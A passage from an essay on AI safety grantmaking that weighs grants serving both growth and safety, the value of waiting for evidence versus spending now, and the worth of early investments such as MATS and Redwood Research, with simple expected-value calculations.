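Secure networks are one of several investments that could serve both growth and safety. Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered pandemics includes protective equipment, buildings that limit the spread of disease, detectors for unfamiliar germs, and faster vaccines and drugs. Some of these would also reduce ordinary illness.

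In an interview with Forbes India, Cari Tuna argues that safety can directly help progress. She compares AI to nuclear energy, which she says was "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States because of early accidents. She thinks better rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. If AI follows the same pattern, preventing an early disaster will also protect AI's economic benefits. But rules can slow a technology without making it much safer, so the effect depends on which rules a grant helps bring about.

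A grant with two aims can be worse than two separate grants. Suppose a joint grant yields 30 if AI risk is large and tractable and 7 if it is small or intractable. Using the payoffs in the table, a donor who instead puts 22% of the money into targeted work and the rest into growth gets 30 and 7.8, so the separate grants are better. The joint grant would have to yield more than 7.8 in the second case to be better.

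If targeted work might backfire, the separate grants would yield about −3, while a joint grant for secure networks might still yield 7. That would be a good reason to accept a slightly lower return when the risk is small. Donors should still estimate both benefits separately, because an applicant can easily claim two benefits that are hard to check.

### Waiting for evidence

A donor who doesn't know which future is coming could keep the money until the evidence improves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI risk is large and tractable, and ignore the possibility of backfiring. Spending on targeted work now has an expected value of 20. If the donor could wait, learn for certain which is true, and then choose, the expected value would be:

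20% × 100 + 80% × 10 = 28

Waiting is worth 8 more than spending now if the money does as much good later. If the delay halves the value of targeted work, the total for waiting falls to 18 and the donor should spend now. Waiting is better only if targeted work keeps at least 60% of its value.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose the donor waits for a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The expected value of waiting is only 22.8, even if nothing is lost by delaying. For waiting to be better, targeted work has to keep at least 82.5% of its value. A donor waiting for research on whether safety methods work on more capable models should therefore ask how soon the results will come and how much they could change the decision.

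Delaying investment in growth usually does less harm than delaying AI safety work. If a donor funds a housing reform a year late, people mostly lose a year of its benefits, but a safety method that arrives after the system it was meant to control may be useless. Delaying safety work does less harm if the danger is several decades away.

Some early grants are worthwhile because they make later ones possible. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows, and it now trains several groups a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. Without programmes like this, Coefficient Giving would have had fewer researchers to fund when it increased its spending. But MATS is one of the successes that Berger chose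 to describe, and a fair estimate of the value of early grants would also include those that failed.

Existing donors also have reason to spend soon because much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger expected new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has now done so. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." If a large share of the new money goes to AI safety, there may soon be too few good organisations to use it.

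New organisations take time to build. OpenAI could call on Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face because Redwood, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, already existed. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* now invites people to start ambitious AI safety projects. Berger has warned that helping to create organisations takes so much staff time that the foundation's AI spending might not rise much in 2026, though he expects the effort to produce results later.

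Money kept in AI companies' shares for later use is also at risk. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in such a world. That may be true if the shares fall because AI has stopped improving. But Chen also mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI, in which case the money would be lost even though AI was still dangerous.

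A donor can spend some money now and hold the rest in reserve. The California water agency started some improvements immediately and put off others until its checks, made every five years, showed that it needed them. It also decided in advance how large a shortage would lead it to act. A donor can set similar conditions for spending the reserve, such as a safety method working on two new generations of models, and a date for deciding what to do with the money if that evidence is still missing.
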